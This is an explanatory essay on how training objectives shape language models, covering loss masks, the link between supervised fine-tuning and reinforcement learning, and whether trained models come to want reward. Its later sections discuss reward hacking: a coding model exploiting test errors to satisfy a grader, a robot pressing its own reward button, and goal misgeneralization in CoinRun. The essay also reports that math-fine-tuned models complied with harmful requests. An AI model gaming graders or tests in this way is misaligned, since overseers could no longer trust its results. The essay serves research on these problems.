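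The network's internal board is imperfect, though, and its flaws reflect the loss. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) suggests that models may treat different boards as the same when they allow the same next moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why by tracing the gradient for a feature to three sources. The first is the prediction of the next token. The second is later predictions, because attention lets later positions use activations from earlier ones, and backpropagation sends the later errors back to those activations. The third is weight sharing, since the same weights process every position and a feature learned in one place therefore tends to appear elsewhere.

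In Othello, the immediate prediction helped build the representation only of squares that affect which moves are legal next. Its influence on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two sources still contributed. The network represents those squares too, but less reliably. Later predictions matter for language too. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and blocked the gradient from later positions, the final loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 without the block.

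### Do different objectives produce the same representations?

Even if representations are a by-product of lowering a loss, different losses may still produce similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' representations are converging. As vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar to each other. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

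Later tests support a narrower claim. Large models can score as similar partly by chance, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the growth in overall similarity mostly disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about each item's nearest neighbours, but not about how far away those neighbours were. Another study found that even this agreement collapsed on larger sets of items, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the collapse to how that study counted neighbours.

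Some of the similarity doesn't come from training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), training made language models less alike, lowering their similarity score from 0.864 with random weights to 0.612.

Comparing a vision model with a language model can't isolate the effect of the objective, because the data differs too. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) kept the underlying world fixed and trained small transformers on seven different tasks about it. The tasks produced visibly different representations. For example, a task about distances produced thread-like shapes, and one about angles produced two-dimensional surfaces. Representations also varied substantially between runs on the same task. Training on several tasks together made the representations more alike. Predicting varied text involves many tasks, which may explain why large language models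 resemble each other as much as they do.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same thing. Overall, there is reasonably good evidence that models converge on local similarities between items, but this is only a weak reason to think that the choice of objective doesn't matter.

### The loss mask

A loss mask is a setting that leaves chosen tokens out of the loss while keeping them in the text. It separates reading a token from learning to produce it:

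$$L_m(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

This is the earlier formula, but it now includes $m_i$, which is 1 for a token that counts toward the loss and 0 for a masked token. A masked token is still part of $x_{<i}$ for every later token.

In supervised fine-tuning, a training example might pair the question "What colour is snow?" with the answer "White". A mask keeps the question out of the loss, so the loss depends only on the probability of "White", however surprising the question was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to respond, not to predict what users ask.

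The question still affects how the weights change. The model computes the probability of "White" using activations at the question's tokens, so the gradient passes back through those activations. *EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about masked reasoning, which has no loss of its own but can still receive a gradient from the answer after it. In the example, the weights that process "snow" change in whatever way makes "White" more likely. No term in the loss depends on the probability of "snow", though that probability may shift as a side effect. A masked token with no unmasked tokens after it contributes nothing to the gradient.

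If the program masks an entire batch, there is no loss to differentiate, so there is no gradient. The model can process a million such tokens and learn nothing from them. (Weight decay or Adam might still move the weights, but not in a way that depends on the new text.) This can happen by accident when developers train agents with reinforcement learning, because they mask web pages and other tool outputs that the model didn't write. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends having the code check that at least one token is unmasked.

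Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used a mask to teach a model about toxic language without teaching it to write any. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from toxic Reddit documents. One version trained normally on all the text. For another, they masked the sentences that a classifier had flagged as possibly or definitely toxic, so the model read them but wasn't trained to produce them. The normally trained version wrote significantly more toxic text than the others. The masked version didn't write more toxic text, but probes on it were better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. A third version, which trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, didn't get better at recognising toxicity. "Understanding" here just means that a probe can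 find the distinction in the activations, but the model could only have learned it from the masked sentences.

Masking a single token can change a model's later behavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) added an invented marker to training documents and masked it, so that the model learned to respond to the marker but not to write it. After later training on risky advice, this model was markedly safer than one trained without the mask, though the reasons are poorly understood.

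A mask doesn't protect a model from bad text either. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to replace about 10% of the tokens in a training set with wrong words that fitted the text before them, chosen without looking at the text after. They put the wrong words either only in the targets, so that the model learned to predict them, or only in the context, so that it learned to predict correct text after them. The wrong words did more damage in the context than in the targets.

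Masking the wrong words out of the loss should therefore help little. In two small models, masking the exact position of every wrong word recovered none of the damage, and one model ended up slightly worse. Part of the reason may be that the mask also removed a tenth of the training targets. Leaving the loss unchanged and adding an input signal that marked each wrong word as unreliable recovered about 40% of the damage.

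### The dataset is part of the objective

Text changes a model's weights only if the program computes a loss on it or on something that comes after it. Masked text can therefore change a model, but only through the loss on later text. The fully masked batch shows that passing a document through a model without computing a loss does not shape the model.

The loss formula defines a task only in combination with the training data. The formula is the same for a cookbook and a physics textbook, but a model has to learn different things to lower the loss on each. The idea of a second channel is appealing because the formula by itself looks too simple to account for everything a model learns.

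Suppose an Othello position has four legal moves. In random games each is equally common, and a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each a probability of 0.25. Now suppose experts in the same position choose one move 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. On expert games, a model that gives each move 0.25 has an average loss of about 1.39, while one that matches the experts' choices gets about 0.59. The loss formula is the same for both kinds of game, but on expert games a model gets a lower loss if it has learned something about strategy.

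Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison by training a second network on games from human championships. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network trained on random games. Much of this gap could be due to quantity, since there were only about 140,000 championship games. The difference inside the networks is more informative. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of one square at a time and measured the effect on the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that affected the prediction were almost exactly the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also affected it, as one would expect if that network had learned which moves are good.

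The choice of data can also hide a distinction. Expert chess players don't make illegal moves and rarely make terrible ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) points out that next-token training on their games therefore gives a model no way to tell illegal moves from terrible ones. To supply the missing information, the paper also tries an objective whose target is all the legal moves in a position.

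The same reasoning applies to documents about how AI systems behave. If such documents change what a model pursues, they do so through the loss on their own tokens or on the tokens that follow them.

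## Is supervised training a form of reinforcement learning?

Supervised training is a form of reinforcement learning in one exact mathematical sense, because its weight update equals a reinforcement learning update with a particular reward and weighting. Researchers have used this result to improve fine-tuning. But the result concerns only the updates, and in practice the two kinds of training usually differ in who writes the text, how the program scores it and what happens afterwards.

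### The two gradients

For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over every answer the model might give:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The weights affect only the probabilities, so the gradient of $J$ is the sum of $r(x,y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all answers. No program can add up that many terms. But calculus gives $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the sum into an average over answers that the model generates:

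$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm based on the policy gradient. (A "policy" is the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions.) The program samples an answer, uses backpropagation to find the weight changes that would make this answer more likely, and multiplies them by the answer's score. The program never differentiates the score, so the score can come from a test suite or a person.

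In supervised training the data supplies the answer, $y^*$, and the program moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. To write this as a policy gradient, Wu and colleagues use importance sampling, a statistical method for computing an average over one source of data from samples of another by giving each sample a weight:

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

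The reward $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the model's output $y$ matches the example $y^*$ exactly and 0 otherwise. The weight is one over the model's probability of that output. The two sides are equal because the weight cancels the probability that the model produces $y^*$.

In the three-token example, the model gave probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to A, B and C, and the next token was C. The supervised step changed the logits by −0.665, −0.245 and +0.910. Suppose the model instead samples a token and gets a reward of 1 for C and 0 for A or B. It picks C about 9% of the time, and the logits then change as they did in the supervised step. The rest of the time they don't change. The average step is therefore −0.060, −0.022 and +0.082, which is 0.090 times the supervised step. Multiplying the average step by 1/0.090, or about 11, gives the supervised step.

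If the example is a whole answer of 100 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the model would produce the full answer about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and that attempt would have a weight of about 10³⁰. The identity still holds, but nobody could train a model this way.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, connect the objectives as well as the gradients. Any probability $p$ is at least $1 + \log p$, so in the simplest case, with a reward of 1 for matching the training example, the expected reward is at least 1 minus the loss. Lowering the loss raises this lower bound. In the example, the supervised step raises the bound from −1.41 to −0.22 and the expected reward from 0.090 to 0.295. The bound is very loose until the model is nearly certain of the training example.

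### Large updates from unlikely tokens

Without the weight, reinforcement learning makes only small expected changes towards a token that the model rarely produces. Supervised training makes its largest changes there. The table gives the change to the correct token's logit for a step of size 1:

| Model's probability of the correct token | Supervised change | Expected policy-gradient change |
|---|---|---|
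| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.090 | 0.910 | 0.082 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Wu and colleagues blame this pattern for much of SFT's trouble with new problems, because rare tokens in the examples can dominate the updates. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "gradient explosion". That name fits the rewritten formula better than the actual computation, because the weight $1/p$ has no upper limit, but the supervised change to a logit can't exceed 1 for any token.

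Wu and colleagues propose a correction called dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability of that token. In the example this is 0.090, which gives exactly the expected policy-gradient step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged its accuracy over five tests. Ordinary SFT raised the average from 15.9% to 18.0%, and dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.6%.

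But an unlikely token may be what the example is meant to teach. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 medical questions, its average score on three medical tests rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with ordinary SFT but fell to 29.2% with dynamic fine-tuning. They found that the model had drifted far from its original behaviour, and adding a penalty for this drift raised the average to 42.0%. With 100,000 questions, however, dynamic fine-tuning beat ordinary SFT by 38.1% to 35.7%.

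*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same connection but makes nearly the opposite correction. The model attempts each question twice, and the loss on the expert's solution is multiplied by the share of attempts that failed. Questions the model can't answer therefore get the most weight, though their solutions probably contain many tokens to which it assigns low probability. This method also did better than ordinary SFT, scoring 57.4% against 52.2% on a mathematics test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The original model had scored 56.4%, so most of the advantage came from avoiding the drop that ordinary SFT caused. The algebra describes how the two methods weight examples, but it doesn't determine which weighting is best.

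### Filtered data and implicit rewards

Sometimes the supervised examples are the model's own successful answers. The link to reinforcement learning is then much closer, and needs no enormous weights. If every reward is 0 or 1, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla J = P(r = 1)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, r = 1)}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $P(r=1)$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. The rest is the average supervised gradient over its correct answers. Suppose the model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten. A developer who discards the seven failures and fine-tunes on the three successes moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, whose expected step is 0.3 times as long.

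Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* and extend the result to data that includes answers from earlier versions of a model, which need importance weights. They tested the procedure on 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains. A program checked the model's plans, and they fine-tuned the next version on the valid ones. When several plans solved the same puzzle, they kept only the shortest, so in effect their filter also rewarded brevity. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as at first in two domains and five times as many in the third.

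People can do this kind of filtering without intending to train anything. If users post the chatbot answers they like online and a developer later trains a model on them, the users' choices act as a reward. Corrêa and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's training data included text that people had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share. They warn that such a reward, which nobody specifies, could conflict with a model's safety training.

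"Implicit reward" has another, more abstract meaning in the theory of preference tuning. Reinforcement learning programs often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the KL divergence. This is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, the best possible model $p^*$ satisfies

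$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Some preference-tuning methods use this equation to train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive the ordinary SFT loss in the same framework, under particular assumptions, and conclude that both methods search for an implicit reward. In their derivation the penalty has no effect on SFT's gradient. They suggest smaller steps as a substitute, and in one comparison this raised a model's win rate from 15.6% to 21.5% after later preference tuning.

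The equation gives a reward for almost any change in a model. The supervised step in the three-token example moved the probabilities to 0.452, 0.253 and 0.295. With $\beta = 1$, these are the best possible probabilities if the rewards are about −0.39 for A, 0.03 for B and 1.19 for C. The calculation would give the same rewards if a programmer had reached these probabilities by adding random noise to the weights. An implicit reward therefore describes how the probabilities changed and is not evidence that the model pursues anything.

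### Where the two kinds of training differ

Supervised examples can contain text that the model would never have written, so they can teach it something new. Reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed sometimes, because if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and there is nothing to reinforce. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, ran into this problem with two puzzle games and had to give their models ten steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning could start.

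Ordinary SFT also has no way to mark an answer as bad. At each position it lowers the logit of every token except the one in the training text, even tokens that would have been just as good. Suppose B and C are both acceptable in the three-token example, but the training text contains C. The supervised step lowers B's logit by 0.245. With a reward of 1 for either token, the expected policy-gradient step raises B's logit by 0.163 and C's by 0.060, with the larger increase for B because the model already produces it more often.

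Gan and colleagues add scored alternatives to supervised examples. For each question, they collect one expert solution, three from a stronger model and four from the model being trained. Training then makes answers that score below the group's average less likely. The method, which also limits the weight of unlikely tokens, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on a mathematics test from 46.5% to 70.5%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 60.7%, and a standard reinforcement learning method reached 66.0%.

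Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model's outputs can affect what it sees next. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. In supervised training on an expert's moves, a bad prediction raises the loss, but the next position still comes from the expert's game. If the model plays the game itself, a box it pushes into a corner stays there and can prevent it from getting the reward. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a checking program adds its comments to the prompt after a wrong answer, and the model tries again.

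### Which generalises better?

Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tasks whose rules changed after training. In one card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a text-based street navigation task, the model trained with directions like "north" and was tested with directions like "left". Accuracy per step in the test rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with SFT.

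These results made "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" a common summary of how the two methods differ. But Chu and colleagues started both methods from a model that had already had some SFT, and they found that reinforcement learning needed this initial SFT to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

Lin and colleagues trace much of SFT's failure to the fixed instructions in the training examples. If the commands in Sokoban are always "up", "down", "left" and "right", a model can lower its loss without reading the part of the prompt that defines them. To check this, they told a trained model to use numbers but had the game accept only the old words. It solved 93% of the puzzles, so it could still play and was ignoring the new instruction. They then trained it on examples with randomly chosen command words, and on examples with written reasoning as well. The table gives the share of puzzles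 that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

| Training | Usual commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed commands | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT, varied commands and reasoning | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of examples can cause what looks like a defect in the loss. It is weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the written reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same games with reinforcement learning. Also, they gave reward in Sokoban for choosing the expert's move, so their reinforcement learning was closer to imitation than to playing the game.

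The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics but worse at some other tasks. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test. Weaker models gained little or got worse. Qwen3-14B-Base's coding score also fell, to 20.4%, when its examples came from NuminaMath, a large collection of lower-quality solutions. Wu and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Gan and colleagues all used NuminaMath data in their mathematics experiments, so part of the gain from their corrections may come from limiting the harm done by poor examples.

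In Ren and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned only on mathematics examples reasoned better but also complied with harmful requests more often, after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes". This increase in compliance was much smaller when the examples left out the reasoning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that most comparisons give SFT far less data than reinforcement learning. In their reinforcement learning run, the model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, whereas SFT usually gets one. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse with one correct answer per problem, but came close with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as the reinforcement learning run had produced. SFT matched reinforcement learning when 98,000 answers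 with wrong final results were added, perhaps because wrong answers often contain good intermediate steps.

The best SFT mixture generalised better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from the model that Hou and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. Their results, like Lin and colleagues', show that SFT can pass on what a model learned from rewards, but they don't show that developers could have done without those rewards.

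How to combine the methods is less settled. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some studies find SFT before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the original model is weak and can harm a strong one. It also reports that software bugs explain some published gains over simply running SFT and then reinforcement learning. With the bugs fixed, this simple sequence did best.

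### Which forgets more?

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using reinforcement learning and SFT with many settings for each. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left performance on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting.

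They explain this by how far each method moves the model. Suppose again that B and C are both correct in the three-token example. The closest way for the model to be right every time is to drop A and keep B and C in their old proportion, about 73% to 27%. The KL divergence of these probabilities from the original ones is 1.09. If all the supervised examples contain C, SFT aims for 100% C, and the divergence is 2.41. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the policy gradient, that it ends at the closest solution. (Real updates only approximate this. The step in the example raised B's logit more than C's, so B gained on C.)

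Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation on a small image network that had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. The KL divergence between the old and new network on this task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs, and a similar fit for language models accounted for 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the correct solution closest to the old network, which they could calculate for this simple task.

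Training on the model's own outputs seems to do more to reduce forgetting than penalising bad answers does. In the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of REINFORCE that used only correct answers, which amounts to repeatedly sampling from the model and fine-tuning on its successes. This caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised bad answers but trained only on text from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

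Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reach the same conclusion with models of 1 to 8 billion weights. In most of their reinforcement learning runs, removing the penalty for moving away from the original model did not increase forgetting, so the penalty was not the main thing limiting it. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting, but collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a related method in which a copy of the model that can see a worked example guides the model's own attempts. This also reduces forgetting, without an explicit reward.

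Distance from the original model may not always predict forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the measurement on models that had learned new facts. On one dataset, higher KL divergence from the original model was correlated with more forgetting, as expected. On the other, a set of biomedical questions, it was often correlated with less. Each correlation is based on only six models, so these results cast doubt on the relationship but don't refute it.

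The theory also depends on the target set for each method. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning can preserve old behaviour where SFT loses it, but in its proof only the reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour. It also finds that if a fraction of the SFT data comes from the old task, the model ideally keeps that fraction of its old behaviour.

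Reinforcement learning causes some forgetting of its own, because the useful training data changes as the model does. Problems the model always solves stop affecting its weights, and its way of solving the others shifts. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by saving the better-scoring answers from a reinforcement learning run and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For a Llama model learning to code, the original order left the average success rate per problem 12.4 percentage points below its earlier peak. Shuffling reduced this drop to 4.3 points and raised final accuracy from 53.2% to 57.0%. The drop was smaller with shuffling in all six settings, though final accuracy was slightly lower in two of them. Mixing old successes back into training also helped, in both SFT and reinforcement learning.

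### What the equivalence implies about goals

If a developer trains one copy of a model with ordinary SFT and another with the importance-weighted version, using enough samples that the updates match, both copies end up with the same weights and respond to every input in the same way. They therefore have the same goals, if they have any. So whether the developer describes the training as lowering a loss or raising a reward doesn't show what goals the model has.

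Being able to describe a model's training as reward maximisation doesn't show that the model wants reward. The lack of an explicit reward in supervised fine-tuning also doesn't show that a model has no goals, since the training examples may come from a model that learned from rewards or from users who kept only the answers they liked. Some models do choose their behaviour according to what they believe a grader rewards, but only behavioural tests can establish that a model does this.

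## Does a trained model want low loss or high reward?

A trained model need not want low loss or high reward. Training makes low-loss or high-scoring outputs more likely, but a network can produce them while pursuing some other goal or no goal. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the best-known case for this view. Critics have raised serious objections, and Turner has since withdrawn one of the arguments.

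To tell whether an agent wants reward, one needs a situation where it must choose between getting reward and doing the task. Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The person then lets the robot choose between pressing the button itself and putting rubbish away with the button disconnected. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably makes choices like pressing the button. This definition depends only on behaviour, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

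### The argument

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't “Get Reward”* (2022) starts from the fact that the program scores attempts only after the model has finished them. Changing every score in a batch would therefore affect the next version of the model, but not the answers in that batch.

Ringer compares two ways to get a dog that sits on command. A trainer gives a dog a biscuit each time it sits, and the dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. A breeder tells 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit, though none of them got a biscuit. Ringer thinks reinforcement learning (RL) is more like breeding.

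Ringer also concludes that a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward", since the model never sees the reward. This doesn't follow, because a student can work for a high mark announced only after the course ends, and a model can often predict from a prompt what the grader will check. Ringer accepts, though, that training would favour a model whose internal goal closely matched the reward.

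Turner asks which computations the reward strengthens. When the robot bins a can, its network is processing the can's position and how to grip it. The button press makes the robot's actions more likely in similar situations, largely by strengthening this processing. (The essay first said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner corrected this later in 2022 because it isn't true of RL in general.)

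Suppose the robot then learns that the button changes its weights, and that pressing it could make the robot press it more often in future. The robot has never earned reward by thinking about the button, so its training gives it no particular reason to want this. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because it would then spend more time pressing the button and clear less rubbish.

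Turner acknowledges that thoughts about reward can be reinforced too. If someone buys a pizza because they expect it to be rewarding, and it is, they may become more likely to act on such expectations. The argument therefore depends on what a network is already computing when the reward arrives.

A common counterargument is that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that pursue it. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't generally try to maximise the number of copies of their genes, and many choose not to have children. This one case shows that the inference is invalid, but not how often selection for something produces an agent that pursues it. Evolution also differs from gradient descent in many ways, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to pursue, whereas today's language models have been trained on a great deal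 of text about reward.

Turner also replies that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training favours reaching red things just as strongly as it favours getting reward.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a network aims at reward in a share $p$ of its attempts and at the task itself in the rest, with average scores of $s_R$ and $s_T$. If $z$ is the logit that sets $p$, the policy gradient for $z$ is

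$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(s_R - s_T)$$

If both aims earn the same average score, the gradient is zero, and training favours neither.

Critics answer that training selects equally for reward and its correlates only when they produce equal scores, which is rare because graders make mistakes. Suppose a coding model that aims at working software passes 90% of its tests, while one that aims at satisfying the grader passes 95% by also exploiting errors in the tests. The gradient then favours aiming at the grader. The agent might already care about the task by the time it meets such errors and choose not to exploit them, but it would have to do so consistently, because training reinforces any exploit it stumbles on and uses.

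### CoinRun

The standard example of training that favours a correlate comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The rest of each level varied, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

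They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and the network had learned to go right.

How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to what it is pursuing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin still ran into it in 55.50%. The ordinary agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at staying alive.

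Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned in training to move right or to seek the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

The network also had a second output, called a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. So although the critic was trained to predict reward, it had learned to track something else, which also differed from what guided the agent's actions.

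Another game shows that an agent can come to pursue a means to reward for its own sake. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key always helped. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless.

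More varied training can correct these errors. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original finding and showed that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went for coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within the upper right corner of a maze, the agent sent to find it kept relying on location until that area was quite large. An imperfect correlate can therefore survive training for some time, which slightly weakens the objection about faulty graders.

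Ringer's selection reading makes the CoinRun result less puzzling. Training selected a network that ran to the right, which had always led to the coin. The network's weights stayed the same when the coin was moved, although the agent seems to have changed its mind if one assumes that it wanted the coin in training.

The CoinRun results show that an agent can fail to pursue the thing it was rewarded for, but they are weaker evidence about whether an agent could want reward itself. Nothing in the test levels indicated where the reward was, so an agent that wanted reward and expected to find it on the right would also have run right. The networks also started from random weights and had never been trained on text about reward.

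### The training objective and the learned objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person designed it to, but the cap isn't trying to do so. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier generally doesn't optimise anything itself.

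"Risks from Learned Optimization" reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces also searches this way, there are two optimisers and possibly two objectives. The paper calls the loss or reward used in training the "base objective" and the objective used in the network's own search the "mesa-objective".

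Their example is an agent that gets reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red:

| Situation | Agent pursuing doors | Agent pursuing red things |
|---|---|---|
| Training: all doors are red | Reaches the door, reward 1 | Reaches the door, reward 1 |
| Test: the door is blue and a red object stands elsewhere | Reaches the door, reward 1 | Reaches the red object, reward 0 |

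No reward in the first row could tell the program which of the two agents it had produced.

This is stricter than defining a goal by behaviour. An agent could keep tending towards an outcome without any internal search, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimisation. They did devise a behavioural test for a small grid world. It compares how likely an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some square with how likely it would be under an arbitrary fixed rule. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that reliably went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

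Hubinger and colleagues' distinction contains most of Turner's basic point, but Turner draws a different practical lesson. Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of getting a model to do what people want into giving it the right training objective and getting it to adopt that objective. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) argues that both parts are unnecessary. A loss function doesn't have to express what developers want, because its purpose is to shape the network. On this view, CoinRun's designers needed different levels rather than a reward that better described "get the coin".

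### Theorems and planners

Some RL algorithms provably end up maximising reward. In value iteration, a program keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly updates it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of situation $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $s'$ is the situation the action leads to. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the cleaning robot would get a reward of 100 for pressing its own button, which is two steps away. With a discount of 0.9, the situation next to the button is worth 100, the one before it 90, and the robot's current situation 81. If the best the robot can get by cleaning is 10, it goes to the button, even if it has never pressed it.

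Turner responds that the conditions for such results don't hold in practice. The program above works only if the outcome of every action is known in advance. An agent that learns by experience would have to try every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner makes the same point about people, who can avoid addiction to a drug by never trying it.

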